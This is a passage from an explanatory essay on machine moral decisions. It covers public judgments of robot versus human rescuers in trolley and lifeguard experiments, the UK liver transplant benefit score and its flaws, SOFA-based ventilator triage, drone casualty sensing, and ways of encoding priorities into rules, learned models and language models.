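Visitors to the Moral Machine chose what a driverless car should do but did not judge a human driver in the same position. Other psychologists have compared judgments of humans and robots by describing a human's decision to some people and a robot's identical decision to others.

### The robot at the switch

In 2015, the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues published an experiment about a runaway train in a coal mine. The train will hit a wall and kill the four miners aboard unless a repairman or a repair robot switches it to a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people thought it more permissible for the robot than for the human to sacrifice the one miner. They blamed the human considerably more for switching the train than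 for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot almost equally for either.

Later experiments repeated this pattern only some of the time. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) added drawings to the story and asked people to rate blame on a slider. In the first of its three experiments, with 633 people, the human's average blame was 47.9 for switching the train and 27.8 for leaving it. A mechanical-looking robot's averages were 24.0 and 31.4, so people blamed it slightly more for doing nothing. The pattern didn't appear when the robot looked human, or when the story was worded as directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of onto a side rail.

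A second experiment, with 941 people, failed to reproduce the result, and a third, with 423, reproduced it weakly. Between 23 and 36 percent of participants, depending on the experiment, rejected the idea of blaming a machine at all. They often set the slider to zero, which lowers the robots' averages. Comparing a robot's two scores with each other therefore gives better evidence than comparing either score with the human's.

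In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found that both Japanese and American participants judged a robot more negatively than a human specifically for failing to act. But Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, reran the mine story with 1,002 American adults and found no significant difference between what people thought the repairman and the robot should do. About 73 percent wanted the repairman to switch the train, and 79 percent wanted the robot to. Chen and Xie cite thirteen more recent studies by Malle and colleagues, which found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas but blame humans less for doing nothing.

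We can't explain that remaining difference from the mine story, because it has the usual flaw of trolley problems, where the only way to act is to save more people. Someone who blames the robot for leaving the train alone may think robots have a special duty to save the larger number, or may understand a person who freezes in an emergency but think a robot that stands by is useless.

### Two drunk boaters and a fisherman

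Sundvall and colleagues avoided this flaw by using a scenario in which a human or robot lifeguard saves either the two drunk motorboaters who caused a boating accident or the innocent fisherman. They count eight experiments. Seven randomly assigned people to conditions and had 3,752 participants in total, and the eighth was an open web survey.

In the first study, 216 Finnish speakers each rated one lifeguard's decision on a seven-point approval scale. Approval of the robot was about one point higher when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the drunk pair. For the human lifeguard, the gap was 0.3 points and could have been due to chance. If people simply wanted robots to save as many lives as possible, they would have approved more of the robot when it saved the pair.

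The next two experiments, with 186 and 266 visitors to a Helsinki library, varied the robot's looks and intelligence. People disapproved when a human-like robot saved the drunk pair, whether the story described it as thinking for itself or only following its program. When a floating drone made the same choice, they disapproved only if it was described as thinking for itself.

Sundvall and colleagues then tested whether people disliked the boaters for being rich enough to own a motorboat. They replaced the two boaters with one and told 446 people that he had either high or low status. His status made a small difference to people's judgments, and whether he was guilty made a very large one. When the choice was between one life and another, people judged human and robot lifeguards alike.

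About 19,000 people took the web survey, which ran on the site of Finland's public broadcaster and covered only a robot rescuer. When the boaters were drunk, respondents gave saving the fisherman an average acceptability of 6.3 out of 7 and saving the pair 2.9. When a motor failure caused the crash, the averages were 4.9 and 5.1. So with nobody at fault, respondents rated saving two people only slightly more acceptable than saving one. However, they had all seen the drunk version first, which may have affected their answers.

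The last three experiments separated the effect of guilt from the effect of numbers. In two of them, one with 912 English speakers and one with 811 Czech speakers, either the pair or the fisherman was drunk. In the other, 915 English speakers read that either everyone or nobody was drunk. This table shows the robot's average acceptability score minus the human's for the same decision, so a negative number means that people accepted the robot's decision less.

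| The lifeguard saves | English speakers | Czech speakers |
|---|---|---|
| One drunk person, leaving two sober ones | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| Two drunk people, leaving one sober one | −0.06 (could be chance) | −0.40 |
| One person, leaving two who are equally drunk or sober | −0.49 | Not tested |
| Two people, leaving one who is equally drunk or sober | −0.05 (could be chance) | Not tested |

Participants judged the robot most harshly when it broke both norms by saving fewer people and the guilty one. When everyone was equally responsible, participants clearly preferred saving two, and they judged the robot more harshly than the human for saving one but not for saving two. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly to whichever norm stands out. With drunk boaters, that norm is protecting the innocent, and with equally responsible victims it is saving the larger number.

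People objected more when the robot saved a sober fisherman and left two sober boaters than when it saved a drunk fisherman and left two drunk boaters. The researchers had expected the opposite. The result makes sense if participants cared mainly about who was left to die, since two innocent people drown when the boaters are sober. Participants still wanted the lifeguard to save two people when everyone was drunk, which counts against the idea that they wanted to punish drunkenness.

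### How large the difference is

Sundvall and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimate that people judged robots' decisions 0.17 standard deviations more negatively than humans', a small effect. A standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary. The gap was 0.29 when the lifeguard saved the guilty and a negligible 0.06 when it saved the innocent. It was 0.24 when the lifeguard saved one person and 0.12 when it saved two.

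Approval depended far more on whom the lifeguard saved than on whether the lifeguard was a robot or a human. Saving the guilty instead of the innocent lowered approval by 1.46 standard deviations for robots and 1.15 for humans, a gap that was not significant in an alternative analysis. Saving two people instead of one raised approval by 0.93 for robots and 0.78 for humans, a difference that could be due to chance. In the larger experiments, people also condemned a human for saving the guilty, so *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* exaggerates when it describes human lifeguards as free to make either choice without harsher judgment. That description fits the early experiments fairly well.

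The scale may explain part of the pattern. In the web survey, 72.5 percent of respondents gave the highest possible score to saving the innocent fisherman. When a decision is that popular, a human can hardly score better than a robot, so differences can show up only for decisions people dislike. The experiments also never went beyond two lives against one, and people might well accept a robot that saved five drunk boaters.

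People may be stricter with robots for several reasons. Sundvall suggested, in University of Helsinki's *Robots as rescuers are not allowed to make mistakes*, that people see a human's bad decision as an understandable incident and a robot's as a sign of faulty programming. People may also be more lenient with a human lifeguard, who may be frightened and risks drowning. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites more than 80 experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. That could fit the boating results if a good outcome depends on who survives as well as how many do.

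### Whether a machine should decide at all

Judging a robot's choice is different from agreeing that a robot should make it. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies on this. People disliked having machines make such decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because they thought machines lacked a complete mind.

People's dislike of robot decisions depends on the decision. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people accept a human nurse medicating a patient by force, but not a robot nurse doing so. Yet they accept either one disobeying an order that would violate the patient's wishes. They seem to object to a machine imposing something on a person, rather than to machines making decisions at all.

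The University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* describes research in which people trusted a machine that only gave moral advice less than a human who gave identical advice. They also trusted both human and artificial advisers less for recommending what would benefit the majority, especially when that meant directly harming someone. Even people who agreed with the machine expected to disagree with it in the future.

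This leaves open what a rescue robot should do if it reaches the swimmers alone. If it stops to ask a human operator, both parties may drown. If it goes to one of them without asking, it is following a rule somebody has already chosen, even if that rule is only to head for whoever is nearest. A person who doesn't want machines to decide can still want a human to set the rule beforehand. That would address the worry about minds, but a fixed rule might still miss something a person at the scene would notice.

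### A missing experiment

Sundvall and colleagues open their paper with the scene from *I, Robot*, but their experiments vary guilt, numbers and status, not age or chance of survival. No published experiment appears to have asked people to judge a robot and a human who each choose between saving a child with a low chance of survival and an adult with a higher one.

Judging by the boating results, people will probably condemn a robot somewhat more than a human for making what they think is the wrong choice. That choice is saving Spooner if they think the rescuer should save the child, and saving Sarah if they think it should save whoever is likelier to live. The ventilator surveys don't show which view is more common, because they varied the odds only for adults.

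An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply. Researchers would vary the rescuer, the age of each victim and the odds of survival separately, so that some participants saw the child with a 45 percent chance and others saw the child with an 11 percent chance. They would also have to tell participants that nobody will escape unaided, and let them choose a coin toss. The experiment would need to be large, because people's responses to robot and human rescuers differ only slightly. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need about 400 people in each of the two groups they compare.

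### Expectation as a reason for a different rule

Even if such an experiment found that people judged the robot more strictly, its designers would have little reason to give it a different rule, because people can apply the same norm more strictly to a robot than to a human. In the boating experiments, people wanted robots and humans to make the same choices but were less forgiving when the robot made the wrong one.

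Ethicists distinguish between justifying an action and excusing it. A lifeguard who panics and swims to the wrong person has an excuse, but the choice was still wrong. A robot doesn't panic, and its designers had months to think. Such excuses could explain much of why people judge human and robot rescuers differently. If so, it makes sense to keep the same rule for both and make the robot follow it more reliably. Real differences between the rescuers can also matter. A person may have no duty to swim into a storm that would probably kill them, but a robot can be sent, whatever the public expects of it.

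There is one hint that people want machines to follow a different rule than humans. Chen and Xie report that Kneer and Viehoff (2025), studying the allocation of scarce resources, found people more likely to say that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than that a human should. This could favor lotteries for robots, depending on what people count as fair. Many may think it fair to rescue the innocent, or a child, first.

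Expectations also change with details that shouldn't affect whom a robot rescues. People in Malle's experiments sometimes judged mechanical-looking and human-looking robots differently, though designers could hardly justify giving the two different rules. Chen and Xie found that even mentioning the engineers in the story changes people's judgments.

| Whom participants judged | Said it should switch the train | Said switching was permissible |
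|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 73.1% | 71.1% |
| A robot | 78.7% | 71.1% |
| A robot, with its programming by engineers mentioned | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| The engineers, for how they program the robot | 65.3% | 62.9% |

Support for the sacrifice is about 13 points lower when engineers program a robot to act than when a robot acts, though the same miners die in every version. Most people still supported it, and the difference between the figures for the engineers and the repairman is borderline statistically significant. Chen and Xie suggest that people may accept a tragic exception but dislike making it a standing rule, or may object to giving a machine the job at all. Either way, a company that asks only what a robot should do could build one that the public dislikes after learning that somebody planned its action.

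The strongest expectation in the boating studies would also make a bad rule. A robot that left two drunk people to die because they caused the crash would be punishing them more harshly than any court would for drunken boating. It would have to decide within seconds who was at fault, perhaps only from how a boat was moving. In a paper discussed in MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue more generally that collecting the public's preferences does not justify a machine's morally controversial decisions or make them politically legitimate.

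Public expectation has more force as a practical concern. The University of Helsinki warns that strict standards could make people react very negatively to real decisions and hinder the use of automated systems. A rule that saves slightly fewer people per emergency could save more overall if towns would otherwise refuse to buy the robots. Designers who rely on this argument need evidence that people would reject the robot, and low ratings of an imaginary lifeguard are weak evidence of that. They should also check whether people would accept the rule that saves more lives if it were explained to them in advance.

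## How reliable are survival scores, and whom do they disadvantage?

To send help where it does the most good, a rescuer has to predict how long each person would live with and without it. The UK's National Liver Offering Scheme has ranked most adults waiting for a liver this way since March 2018 and now has more than seven years of published results. They show that a score can save lives but still rank some patients strangely.

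### How the liver score works

When a liver becomes available, a computer scores the compatible patients on the national list, and the patient with the highest score is offered the liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient, including age, diagnosis and blood tests, and six about the donor that go into this transplant benefit score. The score is the patient's predicted survival with that liver minus their predicted survival without a transplant, and it counts only the next five years.

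The unit is days. For each of the next 1,826 days, let pₜ be the chance that the patient is alive on day t with the transplant and qₜ the chance without it. Then

score = Σ (pₜ − qₜ), for t from 1 to 1,826.

This is the daily survival gain, added up over five years. Someone who would die tomorrow without the liver and would certainly live five years with it scores close to the maximum of 1,826. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes the score more simply, as the difference in a patient's chances of being alive in five years. That measure would not distinguish between a patient who will die next month without a transplant and one who will die in four years, whereas counting days gives them different scores.

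The Trust explains that the health service also considered giving priority to the sickest patients or to those likely to live longest after a transplant. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the scheme's developers simulated both approaches and the benefit score on patients whose records they had not used to build the models. The developers judged the benefit score best after comparing deaths on the waiting list and total years of life.

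The scheme also contains a weighted lottery. Patients who need a liver for unusual complications that the score doesn't suit have their own list, ordered by waiting time. For each liver that reaches this stage, the computer picks a list at random, with a 90 percent chance of choosing the scored list and a 10 percent chance of choosing the other. The weights are based on each list's share of new patients. The lottery avoids the need to weigh complications such as unbearable itching against days of predicted survival.

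### Why older patients score higher

A rule that counts years of life ought to favor the young, who usually have more of them to gain. This one does the opposite. Researchers modelled the score using the ages and blood tests of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, with synthetic data for the other characteristics. These are the median predictions:

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
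| Days alive with a transplant, out of five years | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Days alive without one | 263 | 861 |
| Transplant benefit score | 1,317 | 706 |

The older patients' median score is nearly twice the younger patients', although the two groups were equally sick by standard measures of liver disease. The groups overlap, but three-quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116, and three-quarters of the younger ones scored below 1,095. The last row is slightly off because medians don't subtract exactly.

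Almost all of this comes from the second row. The predictions for the two groups differ by 598 days without a transplant but by only 26 days with one, because both groups then live through most of the five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, conclude that the score mostly measures need, even though its designers added the prediction of survival after transplant so that it would measure more than need.

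The time limit can hide how much more one patient would gain from a transplant than another. In an invented example, Arthur, 65, would live nine months without a liver transplant and 12 years with one. Zoe, 35, would live two and a half years without a transplant and 30 years with one.

| Years counted | Arthur's gain in years | Zoe's gain in years | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.25 | 2.5 | Arthur |
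| 10 | 9.25 | 7.5 | Arthur |
| 20 | 11.25 | 17.5 | Zoe |
| Whole life | 11.25 | 27.5 | Zoe |

Zoe's advantage appears only after Arthur would have died anyway, so she scores higher only if the score counts survival over nearly 14 years or more. Extending the window from five years to ten would not change the result. The developers chose five years because they had no data beyond that, and a patient group warned them in 2015 that the limit would understate what younger people gain. More data exist now, but 15-year follow-up has to come from patients who had their transplants 15 years ago, when treatment was different.

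If the aim is to save lives rather than years, the preference for Arthur may well be right. The score compares having this liver with never having one, but Zoe has time to wait for another, and Arthur probably doesn't. About 70 percent of patients who join the routine list get a transplant within two years, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, so giving Arthur the first liver and Zoe the next could save both. If the aim is to gain the most years of life, though, the score measures the wrong thing. The scheme's designers said they wanted both few deaths on the list and the longest survival after joining it.

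Waiting causes harms that neither count includes. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint letter from seven patient groups, someone who had a transplant at 39 describes waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second. The groups asked for the score to account for quality of life and for years gained beyond the limit.

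Younger patients can score high enough to get priority for a liver, but it is much harder for them. In the Edinburgh modelling, an older patient could score high enough for a likely offer while still too well to qualify for the list, whereas many younger patients had to be severely ill to reach such a score. A liver specialist went too far in telling the Financial Times that patients under 45 could never score high enough, however ill they were. The health service replied that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver as the highest scorer in the country, and another 285 had received one by other routes.

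### Did fewer people die?

The best defense of the scheme is Allen and colleagues' finding that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years. They also found that patients lived longer after joining the list and that survival after a transplant did not get worse. Death rates on the list evened out across ages, as one would expect if livers went to older patients who would previously have died waiting.

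Later results are less impressive. The table uses figures for adults on the routine list, taken from NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025).

| Joined the list in | Had a transplant within a year | Died or became too ill within a year | Died or became too ill within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15, before the scheme | 65% | 11% | 14% |
| 2015/16, before the scheme | 67% | 10% | 12% |
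| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| 2020/21, during the pandemic | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 12% |

Among people who joined the waiting list in 2022/23, deaths and removals within two years were back in the range seen before the scheme. Fewer of these patients got a transplant within a year than before 2018, yet slightly fewer died or became too ill for one in that year, which suggests that the score was still directing livers to people in urgent need. But ranking patients can't make up for a shortage of transplants, and some of the patients whom the scheme kept alive in the first year seem to have died or become too ill in the second.

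The early improvement may not have come from the score. Before 2018, livers went to regional centers, which chose among their own patients. The scheme introduced the score and a national list on the same day, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from the national list, or from measuring need better. Either explanation fits the figures. Comparing the score with a national list ranked by need alone would have been a fairer test.

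### The patients whom cancer seemed to protect

The strangest error concerned liver cancer. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), a letter to The Lancet, Attia, Rowe and colleagues added a tumor to simulated patients with chronic liver disease. The tumor raised the score's prediction of how long they would live without a transplant, and a small tumor roughly doubled it. Their predicted benefit from a transplant therefore fell, and they were less likely to be offered a liver.

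This seems to have harmed patients. Attia and colleagues report that cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in the scheme's first three years. They were also 1.58 times as likely as patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

Cancer could appear to help because the developers had built separate models for patients with and without it, from separate groups of people. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 paper on updating the score, reports that the median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 57 in patients without cancer and 21 in those with it. People on the list because of a tumor often have a liver that still works fairly well. Each model could look sensible by itself, and the absurd result appeared only when someone entered the same patient's data into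 both.

Narayanan and colleagues compare this with an older model that predicted asthma made pneumonia less dangerous. Asthmatic patients did fare better in the hospital data, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A machine that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care would have denied these patients the treatment that was keeping them alive.

A reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' article summarizes replies published in The Lancet that July. One group of doctors argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also pointed out that deaths on the waiting list had fallen. Another reply was that MELD, a severity score used abroad and favored by the critics, has problems with cancer patients too. The first reply gives a decent reason to make some cancer patients wait,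 but it doesn't justify a prediction that the same person would live longer with a tumor than without one.

By then the agency had already revised the score, in October 2022, using records of 8,393 people who had joined the list instead of 4,827. Its statisticians also had to deal with two gaps in the data about life without a transplant, the half of the calculation that largely determines the ranking:

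- Doctors had usually given livers to the patients in most danger, who then dropped out of the record of people waiting. Those who remained made waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians can correct for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who did not get a liver, but the correction made the estimates less precise.
- Few patients are still waiting after two years, so there was little to go on for the third, fourth and fifth. The working group agreed to use a simulated survival curve, based partly on other registries.

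So the prediction that Zoe would live two and a half years without a transplant rests partly on an informed guess about people who rarely appear in the data. A small change in that guess could move her a long way up or down the list.

In May 2023 the agency removed the effect of one more factor, whether a patient without cancer was already in the hospital. A formal review later recommended a score based on need, an appeals process, and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft from September 2025. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still listed age. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* reported that November that statisticians were still studying what effect the recommendations would have.

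Deleting age from the score would be a crude fix. Age helps predict who will die soon, so a score without it would send some livers to people who could have waited. Narayanan and colleagues dislike the idea for much the same reason, though they admit it is easier to defend to the public. They would rather collect better data or adjust the score until the ages of the people who receive livers match what society considers fair. Adjusting the score has the advantage that someone would have to state what society considers fair.

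### Ranking patients for ventilators

The liver score is backed by years of records, but during the Covid-19 pandemic many American ventilator protocols relied on a much rougher score, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. It gives zero to four points for problems in each of six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), and a higher total means a greater risk of death. Its designers meant it to describe how sick intensive care patients were, not to choose between them.

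Statisticians check a survival score for discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients by risk. Among pairs in which one patient died and the other lived, it is the percentage in which the one who died had the worse score. Guessing would get 50 percent, and a score that always ranked them correctly would get 100. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a score is well calibrated, about 30 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent die.

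SOFA was poor at predicting which Covid-19 patients who needed ventilators would die. *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score for Determining the Probable Mortality of Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia Requiring Mechanical Ventilation* (Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested the score on 675 such patients. When one patient who died was compared with one who survived, SOFA gave the patient who died the worse score only 59 percent of the time, while age alone ranked the pair correctly 66 percent of the time. A likely reason is that these patients all had failing lungs, which left fewer differences for the score to measure.

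To see what a 59 percent score would be worth, suppose 100 hospitals each have one ventilator and two patients. Every patient dies without the ventilator, and half of all patients would survive with it. In about 25 hospitals, both patients would survive if treated, and in another 25, neither would. In the other 50, only one would, so the choice of patient determines whether anyone lives.

| How the hospitals choose | Survivors |
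|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50 |
| Lower SOFA score | 54 or 55 |
| Younger patient | 58 |
| Perfect prediction | 75 |

The usual argument against drawing lots is that more people die. With a predictor this weak, drawing lots would lead to four or five more deaths in every 100 choices than going by the score, whereas a perfect predictor would save 25 more people than drawing lots. Four or five deaths still matter, but a hospital that chose the patient with the lower score would be turning the other away on very little evidence.

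### When an error reverses the order

Bad calibration distorts a ranking when a score overestimates the risk of death for one group and underestimates it for another. Errors that affect everyone equally don't change the order, so a score that doubled every patient's risk would still rank them correctly.

In *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) studied 113,158 patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 American hospitals. They found that the SOFA score overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. Under a popular crisis protocol, this error would have kept 9.4 percent of all Black patients out of the highest priority group.

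Part of the problem was creatinine, a substance in the blood that SOFA uses to measure kidney function. Long-term kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans, raises creatinine, so a patient can be given points for a condition they have lived with for years. Leaving creatinine out reduced the racial gap. The score does not include race, so checking its inputs for race would not have revealed the problem.

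This can change who gets help. In an invented example, Denise, who is Black, has a 70 percent chance of surviving on a ventilator, and Carol, who is white, has a 65 percent chance. Both will die without a ventilator.

| | True chance of survival | Error in the score | Estimated chance | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | 70% | 5 points too low | 65% | Second |
| Carol | 65% | 5 points too high | 70% | First |

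An error of five points in each direction is enough to reverse the order. If 1,000 hospitals faced this choice, about 650 patients would survive instead of 700. The 50 extra deaths are a failure by the rule's own standard. The error puts people like Denise second every time, so it doesn't even out across cases.

Random errors are fairer, but they add up quickly. A survival gain is the difference between two estimates, so comparing two people's gains takes four. If each estimate is typically off by five points and the errors are independent, the comparison is typically off by ten. A true difference of ten points would then be reversed about 16 percent of the time, and a difference of five points about 31 percent. Mistakes are most common when the difference is small, which is also when they do the least harm. This is a good reason to treat close estimates as ties, with a wider margin when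 the estimates are less accurate.

The robot in *I, Robot* needed to estimate only each victim's chance of surviving if rescued, since neither could escape unaided. The two estimates were 34 points apart, a gap large enough that the robot would have picked the person with the better odds about eight times in nine even if each estimate was typically off by 20 points. The film leaves out how a robot looking through the window of a sinking car could arrive at a figure like 11 percent.

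### Estimates from drones and robots

A drone over a disaster has a camera, and perhaps a thermal sensor and a loudspeaker, but it lacks a hospital's blood tests and records. The heart-rate readings mentioned earlier were off by 14.3 beats a minute overall. An error of that size could send help to the wrong casualty first, although it might look tolerable in a table of average results. For example, if a protocol gave top priority to anyone above 120 beats a minute, a drone could read a casualty at 112 as 126 and one at 125 as 111.

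This is why Longo wants evaluations to count how often an error moves someone into a different priority group, how often a system misses people, and how often it gets no usable reading, none of which average accuracy reveals.

Missing readings may matter more than wrong ones. Motion, poor exposure, blood, dirt and skin tone all affect a drone's measurements. Some of these, such as blood, are also signs of injury, so a system that skipped casualties it couldn't read would tend to skip the people it was built to find. Errors related to skin tone raise the same concern as SOFA, because they could repeatedly affect the same people. Camera systems for detecting whether someone is conscious have trouble with slight movements, shifting clothing and changing conditions, all common outdoors.

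Few of these systems have been used in a real disaster. Longo noted in November 2026 that even the most advanced still depend on volunteers, scripted behavior or synthetic data. A volunteer who lies still on request has a normal pulse and clean skin, and an actor groans on cue. Tests like these can show that a system fails, since one that can't assess a healthy person on a lawn will not do better in rubble, but passing them is little evidence of how it would perform on the dying.

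The DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency, is more realistic. Teams send drones and ground robots into staged disasters to find casualties and report their injuries and vital signs. Robots can earn points for detecting simulated wounds, but because the victims are actors and mannequins, the challenge can't show whether a real person with those injuries would have lived.

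That last gap is the hardest to close. To estimate a chance of survival, a machine needs records that link its sensor readings to what later happened to the patient, with and without help. For livers, the UK had thousands of such records and still produced a score that treated cancer as an advantage. For people trapped in cars or under buildings, researchers would have to link sensor readings from real rescues to hospital outcomes, and people nobody reached in time would often be missing from the data. Longo also warns that being visible to the system could come to mean being eligible for rescue. A designer can prevent the simplest version of this by making the machine report an unreadable casualty as unknown, rather than as low priority or dead, and send someone to look.

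## Can a machine be made to follow a chosen set of priorities?

Even with perfect survival estimates, a rescue machine would need priorities to decide whom to save first. Designers can write these as a fixed rule or score, fit a model to many people's choices, or describe the priorities in words to a language model.

| Method | What the designer needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or score | An exact statement of the norm, using things the machine can measure | An absurd answer in a case nobody foresaw |
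| Model learned from choices | Many answers from people whose views should count | It copies people's mistakes and blurs their disagreements |
| Steered language model | A description of the priorities, and tests that the model follows it | It follows the description only partly, or differently when the wording changes |

A fixed rule is the easiest to inspect. A programmer can write "Go to the person with the larger survival gain, and draw lots if the gains are within five points" in a few lines of code, and an inspector can test it on a million invented emergencies before a robot enters the water. Outside doctors found the liver score's error about tumors in much the same way.

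Unforeseen cases are harder. Suppose one swimmer is holding another above the water. A robot that treats them as two separate people may take the stronger one first and drown the other. Its designers can add an exception only if they foresee the case.

### Learning the weights from people's choices

Kidney allocation has become a common test for the second method. Researchers run something like a conjoint experiment, in which people choose which of two invented patients gets the only kidney, and fit a weight to each attribute. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model,

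ln(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = Σ weight × (A's value − B's value),

added up over all the attributes. Suppose the weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each child. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two children, while patient B would gain 20 years and has none. The children add 1 and the years subtract 1, so the model predicts an even split. If A had a third child, it would predict that 62 percent choose A.

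Many people don't reason this way. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 American adults about who should get a kidney and why. Half of them used thresholds or something similar. One counted only whether a patient had any children, because losing a parent seemed terrible whether it happened to one child or two. For that person, A's third child would change nothing. Another gave waiting time more weight when patients were otherwise alike, which a model with one fixed weight per attribute can't represent.

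People also had different reasons for favoring patients who had waited longest. Some did so because they thought a long wait meant greater urgency, some because those patients had suffered longer on dialysis, and others because it was only fair. A model trained only on their choices could predict those choices well and still be wrong in a new case. If a patient has waited eight years but is stable, the people who cared about urgency would no longer put that patient first.

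Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their minds about what mattered while explaining themselves, and six were unsure of some decisions. Many said that weighing factors best described what they were doing, but they couldn't give exact weights. Twenty interviews can't show how common any of this is in the population, but they do show that the standard formula misdescribes some people. A neural network can learn thresholds and exceptions, but nobody can easily read the rule it has learned, so it lacks the main advantage of a written rule. Seventeen of the 20 wanted AI to be used cautiously here, with a good deal of human oversight.

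### When people change their answers

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, tested whether people's choices are stable enough to learn from. It analyzed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them.

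When people saw the same pair of patients again, they changed their answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the pair. They changed it least often when nearly every attribute favored the same patient, and most often when some attributes favored one patient and some the other. A machine would most need guidance on these harder pairs.

Inconsistent answers limit how accurately any learned model can predict a person's choices. If someone gives their less usual answer to a pair 20 percent of the time, even a model that always predicts the usual one will be wrong 20 percent of the time. The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's answers. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the people whose answers and apparent weights both shifted most than for the steadiest people. Its predictions for those who shifted most also tended to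 get worse over time.

Some of this variation may be learning rather than noise to be averaged out. Over the sessions, the steadier participants relied more and more on the attribute they cared about most. They may have been tired and taking a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they really thought. A designer should trust their early answers in the first case and their later answers in the second. The choices look the same either way, so researchers would have to ask people for their reasons.

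Pooling many people's answers is also a problem because people disagree. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds separate patterns in human answers to the Moral Machine. Answers that favor vulnerable people account for 59 percent of the comparisons, and answers that favor people of high status account for 26 percent. A single model fitted to all the answers would favor the vulnerable less than the first pattern does and give some weight to status, a compromise that few people seem likely to want in a rescue robot.

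### What language models choose by default

A designer can describe priorities to a language model in ordinary words instead of giving it a table of weights. But the model already favors some priorities without such instructions. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that all 11 models it tested ranked justice above other medical values, such as the patient's benefit. The models mostly took justice to mean equal shares rather than more for those in greater need. A hospital that wanted to give priority to the worst-off would have to override that default.

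Researchers often compare such defaults with the Moral Machine's results. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, did this for 75 versions of models from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025. For each model, Takemoto measured how strongly nine factors, such as age and group size, affected its choices, and then calculated how far those nine numbers were from the human averages. Larger models were closer. The distance D shrinks with the model's size S roughly as

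D ∝ S^(−0.10),

so a model ten times as large is about 21 percent closer, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size explains only about half of the variation. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

However, moving closer to the average human preferences is a doubtful goal. Those averages include mild preferences for saving women and people of high status, so a model that ignored sex would count as further from human opinion. Yet nearly everyone wants cars to ignore sex when a survey allows that answer.

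Models may also decline to choose, depending on the options they are given. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) let six models, including Qwen3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, pass Moral Machine dilemmas to a human, and they did so in 68 to 100 percent of cases. Yet in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models could settle a choice between patients with a coin flip but rarely did. Passing the decision to a human is more practical at a hospital desk than during a rescue at sea.

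### Does the same model give the same answer twice?

Two tests from 2026 seem to disagree about how consistent language models are. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) told models to reason within one school of ethics, such as utilitarianism, and asked each model three versions of a question about the same situation. They used another AI system and human annotators to help turn the answers into logical statements, then checked pairs of answers for contradictions. In the worst case, the answers in 78 percent of pairs contradicted each other.

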